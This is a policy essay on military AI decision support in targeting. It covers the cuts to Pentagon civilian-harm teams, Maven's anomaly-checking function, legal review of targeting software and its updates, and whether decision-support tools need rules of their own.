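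### The rise and fall of American civilian-harm teams

Civilian-harm teams combine several of these safeguards. The Pentagon built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the airport. US personnel followed a white car for about eight hours and concluded that the containers its driver loaded held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

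An Air Force investigation blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. A child had been visible on the video two minutes before the launch. The investigator recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge its assumptions. No AI recommendation led to this strike, but the staff made a familiar omission when they collected hours of evidence without seriously testing whether it had an innocent explanation.

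In 2018, Congress required a policy on civilian harm. Just Security traces the Pentagon's plan of August 2022 to press reports about botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to pressure from civil society. The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. One action was to map the presence of civilians in real time, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). By Crootof's count, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work.

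The programme was slow even before anyone tried to end it. DoD OIG found that hiring took too long and that the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Then the Army and the Pentagon's policy office proposed to abolish or shrink much of the programme. Defense Secretary Hegseth never announced a decision, but staff left, the committee stopped meeting and the Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to open that October. By the end of September 2025 the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives.

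Senior officers had opposed the cuts. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes a poll in which Hegseth offered commanders three options: a 65 per cent cut in staff, a small office in Washington, or abolition of the program. Nine chose the staff cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

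Accounts of the size of the cuts differ. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff fell by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people across several teams, and from ten to one at Central Command. Defense One reports that staff fell from just under 200 to around two dozen, some of them part-time, and from 16 to one at Central Command. The sources may be counting different teams or posts. Both report that one person remained at Central Command, which planned the attack on Iran and had said it needed at least nine. According to Turse, the Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine.

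The Pentagon's figures on civilian deaths do not show whether the teams saved lives. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian death from its operations in 2023, two in 2024 and 153 in 2025. Defense One attributes all 153 deaths to the air campaign in Yemen, and most of them to two strikes. The United States was bombing far more heavily that spring and had loosened its rules, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the cuts. The Pentagon's counts have also often been much lower than those of outside monitors.

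The commanders' protest is better evidence. Officers who wanted fewer restraints could easily have said so, and those with experience of air wars asked to keep the staff. But they were also defending their own posts, and they did not compare strikes with and without a review. At Minab, a team that started from a map of where people lived would have had a source independent of the target record, which is a good reason to think it might have found the school, though the officials on the inquiry were unsure.

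The effort had cost around $80 million a year, about as much as a few dozen Tomahawk missiles. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff, but in August this was still only a proposal. DoD OIG had asked for a plan to ensure that the Pentagon met its legal duties on civilian harm. Colby's office replied that no plan was needed because the centre still had full-time staff. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Military Times, 2026) reports that at a House hearing in May 2026, two days after the inspector general's report came out, the Democrat Adam Smith told Army leaders, "You are in violation of the law right now". The Army secretary attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation.

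### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

The function that Palantir added to Maven after Minab also looks for facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it caught, how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

The function addresses a weakness in most targeting software, which searches for reasons to strike. It takes little staff time until it flags something. Its value depends on what operators do with the targets it does not flag. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are wrongly listed and that reviewers alone would catch three, leaving two. If the software catches four, only one remains, even if reviewers stop checking the targets it does not flag. If it catches two and reviewers stop checking the rest, three remain, and civilians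 are worse off than they were without the software.

An armed force can find out which case applies by testing the function on sites whose true use it knows. The check also needs to draw on sources outside the target's file, because rereading one outdated entry won't reveal any inconsistency.

The Center of Excellence has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm from past strikes, Turse reports. The assistant might help nine people do more, but the centre has lost the database meant to collect standard records of incidents of civilian harm. Without those records, it is hard to learn whether predicted casualties match the real ones.

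### Legal review of the software and its updates

An operator cannot tell from one recommendation whether the whole system is fit for use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to answer a similar question when they develop or acquire a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", namely whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

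Lawyers disagree about whether advisory software should be reviewed as part of a method of warfare. A program that schedules lorry repairs clearly should not, but there is a good case for reviewing one that nominates people for attack, because it shapes how an army fights. The case is stronger when there are fewer steps between approval and attack. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes software that can connect the sensor to the weapon once a person has approved the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targeting information by phone or tablet.

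A useful review would set the conditions of use, such as the region, the type of target and the highest acceptable false-positive rate. It would also have to continue after the first approval. For example, when Maven moved from Claude to other models, its recommendations could have changed while the screen looked the same.

A full review after every update would be impractical, but a fixed test can catch large changes. Suppose the old version wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilian sites and the new one 4 per cent. On 500 known civilian sites, the expected number of errors rises from ten to 20, which is unlikely to be chance. On 50 sites it rises from one to two, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Running the test may take hours, but experts need much longer to build a good set of sites.

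The Pentagon is trying to shorten reviews of counter-drone systems. A September 2026 memo sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, the services may repeat a safety review for the same system and use only after a "material change" that creates new risk. The memo does not cover Maven. If the Pentagon applied such a rule to targeting software, repeat safety reviews would depend largely on who decides whether a new model or data source is a material change.

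Early review can also save money. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) point out that the law of armed conflict does not require companies to make their products compliant. A defence ministry that raises legal problems only after delivery may have to choose between an expensive redesign and unlawful use. Sari and Evans also criticise British guidance that devotes almost 50 paragraphs to the ethics of military AI and three to the law. Because states rarely publish their legal reviews, there is no public evidence of how many errors these reviews have prevented in decision-support systems.

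### Which rules bind, and which mention decision support

The rules that bind states say nothing specific about decision support, and the texts that discuss it in detail bind nobody.

| Rule or text | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I and customary law | Yes, though the protocol binds only its parties | Without naming it, through the rules on attacks |
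| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, on Pentagon staff, as internal policy | Mainly where it is part of a weapon |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | No | Yes, within military AI generally |
| UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 (2024) | No | Yes, within military AI generally |
| Red Cross recommendations | No | Yes, by name |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva | No treaty by late 2026 | Not their main subject |

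The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate" human judgment, can apply to software built into a weapon to find or rank targets. On most readings, it does not cover a separate program that sends a target list to a planning cell, even though the list may determine who is killed.

Under the Political Declaration, an American initiative that more than 30 states endorsed, governments should train the people who use military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. Resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. Sari and Evans note that it passed 159 to two, with five abstentions. Neither document specifies how long a review should take or what a screen should show. The ICRC comes closest by calling for outputs that users can challenge, a second source and time to deliberate, but it lets armed forces decide how much time.

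Congress has been considering its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a committee approved a wider set of rules. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) still see important gaps in civilian protection in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

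Requiring human authority would not by itself have changed much at Minab, where people approved the target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Even the modest rules have stalled. The House passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked theirs in protest at the war with Iran, and the Senate version had not moved by October, War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports. That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the bill.

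### Does decision support need rules of its own?

One view is that states should apply the law they already have. The duty to verify a target is the same whether a program or a sergeant proposes it. Based on the leaked facts, the approvals before Minab would have been hard to justify under existing law, so the problem was noncompliance. Crootof argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. New rules would also have to define decision support. If the definition includes every spreadsheet that ranks targets, the rules will be unworkable, but if it covers only machine learning, an army can avoid them by using older software.

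Supporters of special rules reply that "feasible" leaves too much to the commander who wants the strike. Lawyers can argue for years about whether a 20-second check was feasible, but an inspector can establish in an afternoon, before anyone has died, whether a cell broke a limit of 18 targets per reviewer. The safeguards in the Geneva talks, such as limits on where a weapon may operate, do little to help an analyst who has too many names to check.

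Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: bring decision support into the talks on autonomous weapons, open separate talks, or make no special rules. They think any of these could be justified and that the choice will depend on political will. Adding the subject to the existing talks would use diplomats' experience but could slow negotiations that are already difficult. Separate talks would allow more attention to how people use advice but would require staff for another forum.

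Sari and Evans take a middle position, accepting that existing law governs military AI but seeing great uncertainty about what it requires in practice. They want the British defence ministry to work that out and tell industry. This position seems the most convincing because the duties in Article 57 are broad enough to cover targeting software, but an operator needs an order that specifies the second source, the review time and the cases that must go to a superior. A defence ministry can issue such an order in weeks, and its allies can copy it without waiting for a treaty.

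The next minister can cancel internal orders. A law doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will last either, since the US civilian-harm programme was backed by statute and still lost most of its staff. But the statute did give the inspector general and Congress a standard to hold the Pentagon to. A treaty on decision support would probably cover only whether a strike is lawful. If commanders want officers to ask what a lawful strike will achieve, they will have to add that question to the approval form themselves.
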